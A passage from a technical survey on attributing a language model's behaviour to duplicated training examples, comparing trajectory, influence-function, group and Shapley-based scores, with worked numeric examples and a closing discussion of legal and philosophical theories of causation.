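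Unrolled differentiation estimates this effect by slightly lowering the weight of an example's gradient at the steps that used it, then calculating how the change carries through every later step to the final parameters. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, note that this method does not require the model to have converged, and can account for the optimiser and for when the example appeared. However, it needs all the intermediate parameters. Their own method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically stable within each, so six checkpoints were enough in their experiments.

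*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* introduces data value embedding, which stores a vector for each occurrence of an example:

embedding of z at step t = η_t × [product of (I − η_k H_k) over all later steps k] × ∇ℓ(w_t, z)

H_k is the curvature of the loss on the batch at step k. The dot product of this vector with the test text's gradient at the end of training estimates the effect of removing that occurrence. The product in brackets, which has no equivalent in TracIn's formula, shrinks an example's effect whenever later steps train on similar data.

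For the five copies, each later visit multiplies the effect on the prediction by 0.7. The estimate for copy k is therefore

0.3 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.7⁵⁻ᵏ = 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 0.072

An early copy has a larger gradient, but more copies come after it and shrink its effect, and the two factors cancel exactly. All five copies get 0.072, the true effect of removing one. These scores sum to 0.360, less than half of the group effect of 0.832. A method that follows the training run can therefore still give copies low scores. TracIn gives them higher scores because it measures the improvement each time training visits a copy and does not account for whether another copy would have made up for a missing one.

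The two kinds of score can even rank copies in opposite orders if the model forgets. Suppose that after each visit, training on other data moves the prediction a tenth of the way back to where it started:

| Copy | Trajectory credit | Effect of removing this visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.219 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.168 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.116 | 0.104 |
| Sum | 0.938 | 0.333 |

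The first copy has the most credit, but removing the last copy would change the final prediction most in this run. The copies' credits also no longer sum to the group effect. The group effect equals the final prediction, 0.657, because the prediction would have stayed at zero without any copies. The copies' combined credit is higher, at 0.938, because the other data has a credit of −0.281 for undoing part of the learning.

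If training continued with more copies, each visit to a copy would eventually add about 0.081 to the copies' credit, and the other data's credit would fall by the same amount immediately afterwards. The copies' total credit would keep growing while the model stayed the same. The credits therefore sum to the total change over the whole training set, but the credit for a group of copies need not equal what the model would lose without that group.

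Hubble found that copies confined to the first quarter of training left no memorisation in the final model. TracIn would probably still give those copies positive credit for lowering the loss at the time, and give negative credit to the later data. But an accurate estimate of how removing the copies would affect the final model would be close to zero.

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* describes a similar case, in which the test text was identical to one of a GPT-2 model's training texts. After one epoch, a related passage about war history had the highest score. The identical text ranked first only after the second and third epochs. The paper's explanation is that later training had weakened the effect of the first pass over the identical text.

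The same paper found a broader pattern in Pythia-410M, a language model trained on 1% of the Pile. On average, examples from the very start of training had high influence on the final model, those from a long stretch afterwards had little, and influence then rose gradually towards the end. An example's influence fell most when later examples resembled it, and copies reduce each other's influence in the same way.

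### How accurate the removal estimates are

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked such estimates against retraining. For each tested example, they repeated the run with that example removed at one step and the rest of the training sequence unchanged, then measured the difference in the final loss. They computed the rank correlation between these measured effects and the estimates.

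The largest correctable error came from the optimiser. Existing formulas assume plain SGD, but developers usually train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the update for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared the two:

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
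| Same | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Same | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect of removing an example as linear. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example's use and the end of training. For examples used near the end, the AdamW formula ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly. Estimates for the earliest copies of a text are therefore likely to be the least reliable, and any real difference between early and late copies will be hard to separate from this error.

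*MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports a similar limit for MAGIC, another unrolling method. Over a short window of training, MAGIC's scores predicted the results of retraining without the data. Over a full run, the calculation overflowed, and a version with clipped values did not predict the retraining results. Rankings of examples from one run did not hold in another, though patterns for whole families of examples did.

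These correlations do not measure how accurately TracIn performs its own task, because TracIn does not estimate the effect of removing examples. But the optimiser can also make its credits inaccurate. AdamW uses a running average of gradients that often gives the newest gradient a weight of only a tenth and spreads the rest of its effect over later steps. Part of the improvement due to one copy therefore occurs while the model is training on other examples. A TracIn formula that assumes SGD will misplace that credit, and the scores may not sum to the actual change in loss.

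Recording the necessary gradients now adds fairly little to training time, at least for fine-tuning. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) stored compressed gradients for each example, along with curvature statistics, during the normal training pass. This increased training time by 2.6% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. Both runs trained only small sets of added weights.

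### Adding up influence along a path

Influence functions give copies low scores because they measure the slope only at the end, when all the copies are already in place. Integrated Influence, which Yang and colleagues proposed for examples the model fits perfectly, adds up influence along a path from a baseline dataset to the real one. The baseline has the same inputs but uninformative targets, which gradually change into the real targets along the path. Each example's score is the total effect of the changes in its own target, and the scores sum exactly to the difference in test loss between the real model and the baseline model.

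The ridge example shows what this does to copies. It is easiest to start with a variant of the path that changes weights instead of targets. Let the weights of all n copies rise together from 0 to 1. At weight w, the data is equivalent to nw full copies, so the influence function for one copy is r₀a/(1+nwa)². Integrating over w gives

∫₀¹ r₀a/(1+nwa)² dw = (r₀/n) × [1 − 1/(1+na)] = r₀a/(1+na)

The group effect is r₀na/(1+na), so each copy gets exactly one nth of it. With ten copies and a = r₀ = 1, each copy's share is 0.091, compared with 0.0083 for the influence function at full weight. The shares are equal for any smooth curve, not just the one from ridge regression, because at every point on the path the copies are interchangeable and their influences sum to the slope of the group effect.

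Equal credit depends on raising all the copies' weights together. If each copy's weight rose from 0 to 1 before the next one's began to rise, the first of the ten copies would get a credit of 0.5 and the last 0.0091. These credits are the steps of the copy curve, as in TracIn with one visit per copy.

The path that Yang and colleagues actually use, through the targets, can give the same answer. In ridge regression, the prediction is linear in the targets, so if a copy's target moves from a baseline value ȳ to its real value y, its score for the prediction is

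a/(1+na) × (y − ȳ)

Suppose the other data stays fixed. If the baseline target ȳ of every copy is the model's prediction without any of the copies, then y − ȳ is r₀, and each copy gets the equal share. If the baseline is instead the trained model's own prediction, y − ȳ is the small remaining error r₀/(1+na), and the score becomes the ordinary influence function. Yang and colleagues prove the general version of the second result for squared loss.

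For ten copies, changing only the baseline changes each score by a factor of 11. Yang and colleagues choose their baseline with a technique based on machine unlearning, and it changes targets across the whole training set. The scores of a group of copies then need not sum to the group's effect, because other examples can share the credit. The method also has to fit models at several points along the path, which would take a lot of computation for a large language model.

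### Scores from the final checkpoint alone

Many attribution methods for large models use only the finished model. Identical copies of an example have identical gradients in that model, so they get identical scores regardless of when they appeared in training. Some results published under the name TracIn also use only the finished model. For example, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) computes its TracIn scores from the final checkpoint alone, so they do not add up credit over the course of training.

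The simplest score of this kind is the dot product of the training example's gradient with the test text's gradient. Both gradients shrink as the model memorises a text, so the text's score against itself falls. In the five-copy example, if the initial gradient has length 1, this score is 1 before training, 0.7² = 0.49 after one copy, 0.028 after five and 0.0008 after ten.

Another common practice is to divide each gradient by its length, so that the score depends only on direction. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains that some unusual training examples have very large gradients, which make a plain dot product overestimate their influence on everything. Normalisation also stops well-learned examples from scoring lower just because their gradients are small. A text scored against itself gets 1 whether the training data contains one copy or a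 thousand, as long as its gradient isn't exactly zero.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents TrackStar, a normalised score that corrects for the optimiser and for curvature. Chang and colleagues applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of C4. They checked whether the top-ranked passages stated the fact that the model had to complete. They also ran a "tail-patch" test, which trains the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measures the rise in the probability of the correct answer.

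| Method | Ranking score for passages that state the fact | Tail-patch gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product, not normalised | 0.003 | 0.04 points |
| Normalised | 0.252 | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 points |
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.687 | 0.83 points |

The ranking score is the average of one divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact. Normalisation made by far the largest difference among the gradient methods. Chang and colleagues say this is largely because the unnormalised score favoured long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. The experiment does not separate the benefit of correcting this from any gain for repeated text.

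Normalisation also discards information needed to divide credit among copies. When the test text is the copied text, every copy scores 1, so the scores don't show each copy's share of the credit, and their sum is just the number of copies. For other test texts, adding copies could raise or lower the score, because it changes both the direction of the gradients and the curvature correction.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tests three methods, including TrackStar, all of which use normalised scores. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with and without all the sentences that carried a given fact or grammatical feature, then checked whether the scores picked out those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always carry the fact or feature.

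Widely repeated facts may remain hard to attribute even with normalisation. In C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact when it occurred 100 to 1,000 times, but the proportion dropped for facts that occurred at least 10,000 times. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns such facts early, so these facts produce little gradient by the end of training, though the researchers also attribute part of the drop to errors in the fact dataset. Their explanation is plausible when a passage states the fact among other material. Once the model knows the fact, the gradient mostly reflects the rest of the passage, and dividing the gradient by its length doesn't change that. When the test text is the whole passage, an exact copy avoids this problem because the two gradients remain identical.

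For a text that already has n copies, the tail-patch test estimates g(n+1) − g(n), the next step on the copy curve, by training on the text once more. After the five visits in the example, that step is only 0.050, so a method that correctly retrieved the copies would get little credit.

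## Treating all copies as one unit

An auditor can test whether a repeated text matters by removing every copy at once. Leave-group-out influence is the change in a model's output after retraining without a chosen group of examples. When the group is all n copies of a text and the output is measured on that text, this influence is the group effect, g(n) − g(0). Redundancy among the copies cannot hide the effect, because none of them remain in the training data.

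Retraining once for every copy group in a web corpus still takes far too much compute, so researchers try to estimate group effects from single-example scores. They also have to decide which texts belong to each group, and this decision can change the credit severalfold.

### Why single-example scores do not add up

The standard estimate for a group is the sum of its members' influence functions. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, trace its errors to two linear approximations. The estimate assumes that the parameters shift in proportion to the weight taken off the group, and that the output changes in proportion to the parameters. This gives

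estimated effect of removing the group = (1/N) ∇f · Σ uᵢ, where uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

Here f is the output, N is the number of training examples, H is the curvature of the average training loss, and uᵢ/N is the estimated parameter shift from removing example i alone. Each example's term stays the same regardless of which other examples are in the group. Ten copies as a group therefore get ten times one copy's score, the same total as ten unrelated texts that each have that score.

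Copies violate this assumption more than any other kind of group, because each is a complete substitute for the rest. The sum overestimates the effect of adding copies and underestimates the effect of removing them. In the ridge regression example with a = 1 and r₀ = 1, the influence function for a new copy is 1 before any copies are in the training data, so the estimated increase in the prediction from adding ten copies is 10. The actual increase is 0.909. Once all ten are in the training data, the estimated decrease from removing them is 0.083, but the actual decrease is again 0.909.

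### Two corrections to the sum

Heo and colleagues keep the linear estimate of the parameter shift but replace the straight-line estimate of the output with a curved one. This adds a term for every pair of group members:

interaction term = (1/2N²) Σ uᵢ·H_f uⱼ, over all i and j in the group

H_f is the curvature of the output f. If f is a loss, a pair's contribution is usually positive when both members push the model in similar directions. For n identical copies, all n² contributions are equal, so the interaction term grows as n², while the sum of the scores grows linearly with n.

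Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, correct the parameter shift instead. They show that the summed estimate amounts to representing the whole group by one average point, which hides differences between members. A total near zero, for example, could come from many weak effects or from strong effects that cancel. They measure the hidden variation with Bregman information, which for a single output is half the variance of the members' influence scores. Their method splits the group into clusters of members with similar effects and finds the best multiplier for each cluster's contribution, using a version of the training objective that leaves out the group's own curvature.

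Identical copies have the same gradient, so a group of them has zero Bregman information. When Choi and colleagues removed random groups of 1% of the training data, groups with more Bregman information tended to have larger errors, with median rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.87 on three models. A group of copies is an exception, because it has a large error despite having zero Bregman information. Splitting it into clusters doesn't help, because every cluster shifts the parameters in the same direction. In the ridge example with ten copies, though, a single multiplier of 11 corrects the estimate from 0.083 to 0.909, provided that the method's damping matches the ridge penalty.

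The two corrections can be compared on this example, for the prediction and for its squared error:

| Estimated effect of removing all ten copies | Fall in prediction | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of influence functions | 0.083 | 0.015 |
| Sum plus interaction term | 0.083 | 0.022 |
| Sum with one multiplier | 0.909 | 0.165 |
| Multiplier and interaction term | 0.909 | 0.992 |
| Actual retraining | 0.909 | 0.992 |

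The interaction term adds nothing to the estimated change in the prediction, because the prediction is linear in the parameters. It adds little to the estimated change in squared error. Each copy's estimated shift is proportional to the model's remaining error, so the interaction between two copies is proportional to the square of that error, which is tiny once the model has learned the text. Most of the shortfall comes from the parameter shift, so the multiplier matters more here than the interaction term.

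The combined estimate is exact only because the loss is squared. When Heo and colleagues added an earlier second-order correction of the parameter shift to their own term in neural networks, the results either barely changed or became much worse.

Neither paper tested its method on duplicates. Heo and colleagues built most of their groups from a random training example and the 399 others with the most similar model outputs. Two images can get nearly the same output probabilities without looking alike, so the examples in these groups may not be duplicates. In all six combinations of dataset and model, with 50 groups each, the interaction term gave the highest rank correlation with retraining, up to 0.67 higher than the plain sum.

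Choi and colleagues used random groups. Going from one cluster to two raised R², which measures how closely the predicted changes match the actual ones, from 0.891 to 0.945 for logistic regression and from 0.965 to 0.975 for an image network. For their reference, they started from the trained model and removed the group's loss while penalising changes to the model's outputs and parameters, rather than retraining in the ordinary way.

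The evidence on redundancy is stronger for adding data than for removing it. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Selecting the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average result of 57.3 across seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from random selection. Selecting with the interaction term gave an average of 66.9.

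The ridge example suggests why the term helps here. With the term, the estimate is that a first copy lowers the squared error by 1 and a second raises it by 1. The actual effect is a drop of 0.75 from the first copy and another 0.14 from the second. The estimates are poor, but they would stop a selection method from choosing the same text twice.

### Scoring clusters instead of copies

Burnat and Davidson avoid the problem of interactions between copies by giving credit to clusters. They call the result a quotient semivalue, semivalues being the family of scores that includes Shapley shares and Banzhaf values. The calculation has five steps:

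1. Compare the training items and link any two that seem to be the same, because their hashes match, their similarity exceeds a threshold or they share a recorded source.
2. Put all items connected by a chain of links into one cluster. An item without links forms its own cluster.
3. Choose what represents each cluster in training, such as a single copy, a fixed number of copies, or all of them with their total weight capped.
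4. Compute Shapley shares or Banzhaf values with the clusters as the players.
5. Divide each cluster's score among the accounts that supplied its items.

In the earlier three-player example, copying a source raised its Shapley total from 2 to 2.33 with two copies and to 2.5 with three. If the copies form one cluster with one representative, the source's Shapley and Banzhaf totals both stay at 2, however many copies there are.

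Whether one copy or all of them represent the cluster also affects what the score measures. Suppose a text has four copies and the other training data stay fixed. The model's completion rate is 0.10 with no copies, 0.60 with one and 0.90 with all four. The cluster's score is then 0.50 if one copy represents it and 0.80 if all four stay in. The lower score describes a model trained on deduplicated data, not the model trained on all four copies.

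Ignoring extra copies is sensible in a market where buyers don't want to pay for them, but in an audit of memorisation it discards the repetition that may have caused the memorisation.

The method can also require a lot of computation. If most training items are unique, there are nearly as many clusters as items, so clustering hardly reduces the number of players. Burnat and Davidson's experiments each used at most a few hundred original examples.

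### Splitting a source into unlike parts

Clustering works against copies because copies resemble each other. A source can also gain credit by dividing its data into parts that don't.

Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both give every reported account its exact Shapley share and prevent a seller from gaining by opening more accounts. Their proof is an example in which sellers A and B have data worth 1 together and nothing separately, so each has a Shapley share of 1/2. A then splits its data between two accounts, and the model needs the data from both of them as well as B's. The three accounts are now equally necessary and get 1/3 each, so A's total rises to 2/3 even though the data and the model haven't changed.

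If n sellers are equally necessary, a seller that splits into k accounts multiplies its payment by nk/(n+k−1). Under unscaled Banzhaf values, A does not gain from splitting in this example. Its total stays at 1/2 with two accounts and falls to 3/8 with three.

The same arithmetic applies to a training corpus with no sellers. If a model needs both halves of a document to answer a question, storing the halves as separate files can raise the document's total Shapley credit and lower the credit of other documents the model needs.

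Burnat and Davidson also prove a positive result. A seller gains nothing from extra accounts if they leave the clusters and their representatives unchanged and do not increase the seller's combined share of any cluster. Their simulated market shows when these conditions hold. The table gives the attacker's payment as a multiple of the honest payment:

| Attack | Shapley over accounts | Clusters by similarity | Clusters by true owner |
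|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-duplicates under extra names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Data split among three names, no copies | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Grouping items by similarity removes the gain from copies and near-duplicates but has no effect on a pure split, because the parts share nothing that would link them. Using records of each item's source did no better, at 1.61. Only knowing who owned each account removed the gain from splitting. The experiment supplied this information, but a real market would need evidence such as account records or licences.

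Dividing a cluster's score among accounts can also give sellers a new incentive to split their accounts. If three accounts share a cluster equally and one seller replaces its account with two, that seller's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Dividing the score according to the number of distinct items each seller supplied avoids this if the market has a fixed rule for who owns a duplicated item.

### Where a copy group ends

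Exact matching is the easiest rule to apply, but it treats two texts as different if even one character differs. Edit distance allows for small changes. Embedding similarity compares lists of numbers that a model computes from each text, so it can group passages that share little wording. The broadest rule would group all texts that convey the same fact.

The effect of the threshold is easy to see in the four-copy example. Suppose that only two of the four texts are now exact copies, each 100 tokens long. A third version has 10 tokens replaced and a fourth has 30, so their edit similarities to the original are 0.90 and 0.70. The model has to complete the ending, which is the same in all four, and each version teaches it equally well. The completion rate still rises from 0.10 to 0.60, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90 as the number of versions in training goes from zero to four. The credit for the group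 that contains the original is:

| Rule for the group | Texts in the group | Effect of removing the group | Shapley share, all texts kept | Shapley share, one text per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Edit similarity above 0.8 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Edit similarity above 0.6 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Under exact matching, removing the group leaves two altered versions in the training data, and the completion rate falls only from 0.90 to 0.80. The altered versions substitute for the group, just as other copies substitute for a single removed copy. Loosening the matching threshold to 0.6 raises the measured effect eightfold, although the model and its training data are unchanged. The Shapley shares vary less because they also count cases where the other versions are absent.

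A threshold that is too loose causes a different error by grouping unrelated pages with the copies. If the group included 16 such pages, removing it would still lower the completion rate by about 0.80, since those pages have little to do with this text. But an equal division would give each member 0.04 instead of 0.20, and most of the credit would go to pages that contributed nothing. A loose threshold is therefore safer for testing whether a repeated text matters than for dividing the credit for it.

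Linking items in chains can group texts whose similarity to each other is below the threshold. Suppose one version differs from the original by 15 tokens, and another differs from that version by 15 different tokens. A threshold of 0.8 puts all three in one cluster, even though the last version has a similarity of only 0.70 to the original. In a large corpus, such chains could connect texts that have almost nothing in common.

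### Thresholds for embeddings

A similarity threshold that catches near-duplicates with one embedding model may miss them with another. Burnat and Davidson simulated near-duplicates by adding random noise to the numerical features of images and news texts, then clustered them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. For images, thresholds of 0.90 and above eliminated the attacker's gain from near-duplicates. For text, thresholds up to 0.90 eliminated it, but at 0.95 and above the attacker received 1.78 times the honest payment, about the same as without clustering.

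The difference comes from the scale of the embeddings. The image vectors had a length of about 28, so the added noise hardly changed their direction, and near-duplicates had a similarity of about 0.9998. The text vectors had a length of 1, so the same noise lowered the similarity to about 0.92, and a threshold of 0.95 missed the near-duplicates. Within a class, unrelated images were also much more alike than unrelated texts. 90% of these image pairs had a similarity below 0.81, while 90% of the text pairs had a similarity below 0.26.

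False links can do more harm than missed ones. In the synthetic market, the attacker's payment after a pure split rose from 1.60 to 1.84 times the honest level when a loose threshold of 0.85 merged independent sellers into shared clusters. In another test with equal division within clusters, wrongly linking items 40% of the time raised the gain to 2.46, while wrongly separating them raised it to only 1.13.

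Burnat and Davidson propose choosing the threshold from a range before using it. The lower limit should be high enough to keep most unrelated items apart and prevent long chains between sellers, and the upper limit low enough to catch most near-duplicates. On STL-10, an image dataset they had not used to develop the procedure, the procedure gave a range of 0.78 to 1.00. The attacker's gain was 1.70 at a threshold of 0.75 and disappeared at 0.80 and above.

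This is encouraging, but whoever runs the procedure must know what kind of near-duplicates to expect. Random noise in an embedding is a much simpler case than a reworded article or a page with a new name and date.

### Why stable rankings do not validate the groups

Similarity clusters can also help with noisy scores. *SCARV* (2026) addresses the problem that rankings of training examples, including the order of near-identical examples, change from one training run to the next. It computes an existing score, such as loss or a TracIn-style score, in several runs with different random seeds. Within each run, it rescales the scores, adds a small bonus for examples that are unlike their neighbours, and pulls the scores of similar examples towards a common value for their cluster. It then takes each example's median score across the runs.

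The main test measured the rank correlation between final rankings from separate repetitions of the procedure. Averaged over several scores and kinds of artificial redundancy, it was:

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Remove near-duplicates, then rank | 0.735 |
| Clusters only | 0.786 |
| Original scores | 0.788 |
| Clusters and median over seeds | 0.890 |
| Median over seeds only | 0.916 |
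| Mean over seeds only | 0.947 |

Almost all of the improvement came from combining several runs, and clustering added nothing on average. Clustering helped mainly when few runs were available. With one or two runs, the full method beat the best alternative without clustering in 31 of 36 comparisons, but with three or more it never did.

On a dataset of question pairs with natural redundancy, the full method was slightly more stable for the loss score than the median alone (0.948 compared with 0.936). The full method scored 0.948 whether the clusters came from word frequencies, sentence embeddings or short sequences of characters, although the share of examples in clusters varied from 2.6% to 6.5%.

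The choice of similarity measure still matters. *SCARV* reports that rankings could remain stable even with random clusters, so stability is no evidence that a cluster contains real duplicates. Stable credit can also be wrong. A method that gave every copy zero in every run would be perfectly stable, and pulling ten near-zero scores towards their average would leave them near zero.

### The same fact in different words

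The widest kind of group contains documents that share a fact but little of their wording. Yu and colleagues built their benchmark of invented facts to test this case. In one task, each fact stated that a made-up function always returned a particular made-up value. A language model wrote the documents as tutorials, reference pages, annotated tests and other genres. An edit-distance rule would probably put most documents about the same fact in separate groups, although each one trains a model to give the same answer.

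For each of 50 facts, Yu and colleagues asked questions in a format that the documents never used, and measured what share of the fact's N documents ranked among the N highest-scoring ones. This share fell as redundancy grew, to below 10% for TRAK and 45% for EK-FAC. Having more documents to find does not by itself explain the fall, because a random ranking would score about 2% at every N.

The benchmark's second task used invented rules for sorting objects into two queues. No gradient-based method found more than 32% of the right documents for this task, at any level of redundancy. Decoys that copied the format of the question but described another function reduced TRAK's score on the first task to almost zero.

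Part of the explanation is the shrinking error that also lowers the scores of exact copies. If p is the probability the model gives the correct next token, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

The gradient of the usual loss, −log p, is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. When p is 99%, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The words that state a well-learned fact can therefore count for less than incidental words that the model finds hard to predict. In one document about a sorting rule, the names of objects scored highest under the usual loss, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Switching to log-odds gradients gave the highest scores to the words for the outcome and moved the document up to 12th.

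Averaging over a whole document weakens the signal further. Yu and colleagues tested fixes for both problems with a simple gradient dot product, on a model trained with decoys and 50 documents per fact. Without either fix, the method found 1% of the right documents. It found 30% when it used only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, 35% when it used log-odds gradients for all tokens, and 100% with both changes. Across six methods, the two changes together raised the average share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

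These figures measure whether a method can find the members of a group, not how much credit the group should get or how to divide it. The right documents were also unusually easy to find by keyword because the names were made up.

A further test on an existing fact-tracing dataset comes closer to measuring a group effect. Yu and colleagues removed the training documents that each attribution method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. If several documents state a fact, the model should keep answering correctly until most of them are gone, so a method has to find the whole group to cause a large drop. At the largest number of removals, using log-odds gradients increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and using them with the ten highest-scoring tokens increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

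## Is a score of zero for every copy a mistake?

Suppose the training data contains ten copies of a text, and any one of them would be enough for the model to learn it. Leave-one-out influence gives each copy a score of zero. The case for taking those zeros at face value is a short argument with an awkward ending:

1. Removing any one copy leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.
2. An example contributed only if removing it would have changed the behaviour.
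3. So no copy contributed.
4. Yet removing all ten copies changes the behaviour, so together they did contribute.

The last two steps contradict each other only if we assume that a group contributes only when at least one of its members does. A defender of the zeros can reject that assumption. The philosopher J. L. Mackie did so for causes in general, treating a set of redundant conditions as a cause while denying that any one of them was. Wright and Puppe (2016) call this position illogical in *Causation*, a survey of the concept in law and philosophy. They instead reject the second premise, and report that almost everyone regards each redundant condition as a cause.

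### Causes that make no difference

The second premise resembles the starting idea of David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation, that a cause is "something that makes a difference". But Lewis did not accept the premise as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that he counted an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, but held that some causes fail this test.

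In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without Suzy's throw, so the shattering did not depend on her throw, even though her throw clearly caused it. Philosophers call this preemption. In symmetric overdetermination, both rocks hit together and either would have been enough. Lewis set such cases aside because he thought people had no clear judgements about them. Wright and Puppe consider this exclusion arbitrary.

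Copies in a training set can be redundant in either way. If the model learns the text completely from the first copy, later copies produce no gradient and resemble Billy's rock. If two copies are in the same batch, they resemble two rocks that hit together. How the data is shuffled determines which case occurs, so a copy that caused the learning in one run may be a backup in the next.

One popular repair for preemption is to hold the backup fixed at what it actually did. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so the comparison is with a case in which Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock still misses. The bottle survives in that case, so Suzy's throw counts as a cause.

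The same method gives another way to interpret trajectory credit. In the earlier example of five visits, each closing 30% of the remaining gap, retraining without one copy lowers the final prediction by 0.072. If we instead delete the first copy's update and keep the other four updates the same size, the prediction falls by 0.300, which is that copy's trajectory credit. The drop is smaller with retraining because the later copies make larger updates. Both drops are counterfactual, but a developer could produce only the first by changing the data.

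One can also attack the first premise, because with a sensitive enough measure, removing one copy nearly always changes something, as it did in the ridge regression example. However, Lewis's version for chancy outcomes requires the chance of the outcome to be much lower without the cause, and the fall from 0.90 to 0.88 in the four-copy example would hardly qualify. Wright and Puppe object more generally to rescuing the test by describing the outcome in finer detail, because with enough detail anything can count as a cause, including the hat that an injured person was wearing. A change in the fifth decimal place of a model's loss does not show whether the model can recite a passage.

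### Necessary elements of a sufficient set

Under the usual legal test, a defendant's conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened "but for" that conduct. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither fire counts as a cause under this test. Courts see redundant causes often enough that lawyers have developed another test for them.

The alternative is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described the idea in 1959, and Richard Wright named and developed it in 1985. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) writes that under this test, A caused B if some set of events that actually occurred, including A, was sufficient for B but would not have been sufficient without A.

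Each of the ten copies passes the test. One copy, the training data without the other nine, and the training procedure are together sufficient for the model to learn the text, but they are not sufficient if that copy is removed. An unrelated page fails, because any sufficient set that includes it remains sufficient without it. The test also works when no copy is enough alone. Wright and Puppe give the example of a measure that needed two votes and received three. Each vote is a cause, because it and one other vote are enough to pass the measure, while the other vote alone is not.

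In practice, learning is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose a cut-off for success. In the four-copy example, the completion rate is 0.10 without the text and rises to 0.60, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90 with one, two, three and four copies. One copy is enough to reach a cut-off of 0.5, while a cut-off of 0.85 takes three. Every copy is a cause in both cases, as it is for any cut-off that the model reaches with all the copies but not without the text.

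Halpern mainly objects that the test lacks a definition of "sufficient". In one of his examples, Pamela drinks poisoned tea, but David shoots her dead before the poison acts. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for her death, so the test seems to count the poison as a cause. Wright and Puppe reply that the causal process has to be complete, and death by poisoning requires a victim who is alive when the poison takes effect. By the same reasoning, a copy that arrives after the model has fully learned the text is not a cause in that run.

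Wright and Puppe, the test's two leading advocates, also disagree about unequal contributions. Suppose a model needs two copies of a passage, and one document contains two while another contains one. Wright's approach counts both documents as causes. Puppe's counts only the first, because it is enough on its own and the second is not. The disagreement disappears if the units are passages instead of documents, because any two of the three copies are then enough.

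A simpler rule from German law treats each of several conditions as a cause if removing any one of them changes nothing but removing all of them prevents the outcome. This rule correctly counts each of ten copies as a cause. But Wright and Puppe point out that if someone adds an unrelated page to the group, the rule counts that page as a cause too.

The choice between crediting the group and crediting each member arose in an insurance dispute during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd*, the UK Supreme Court (Hamblen and Leggatt, 2021) considered a policy that covered losses from disease within 25 miles of a business. The lower court had reasoned that, in a national outbreak, it might be impossible to show that the local cases affected how the authorities reacted. It preferred to treat the disease as one cause with indivisible parts. Its second choice was to treat each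 occurrence as a separate and equally effective cause. The Supreme Court rejected the reading of the policy behind the first analysis and held that each person's illness was a separate occurrence. The contract's wording determined what counted as one occurrence, much as a matching rule determines which examples belong to a copy group.

### Degree of responsibility

NESS gives a yes or a no, so one of two copies and one of a thousand get the same verdict. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a graded measure:

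degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause. Something that isn't a cause has a degree of zero. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. At 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

If one of n copies is enough, the other n − 1 must be removed before the remaining copy matters. Each copy's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/n, the same as its Shapley share when the group effect is 1. If the model needs m > 1 copies, the degree is 1/(n − m + 1), which is larger than the Shapley share. The table shows this for ten copies. The "Halving version" column uses a variant that Halpern mentions, 1/2ᵏ, in which responsibility halves with each further change needed.

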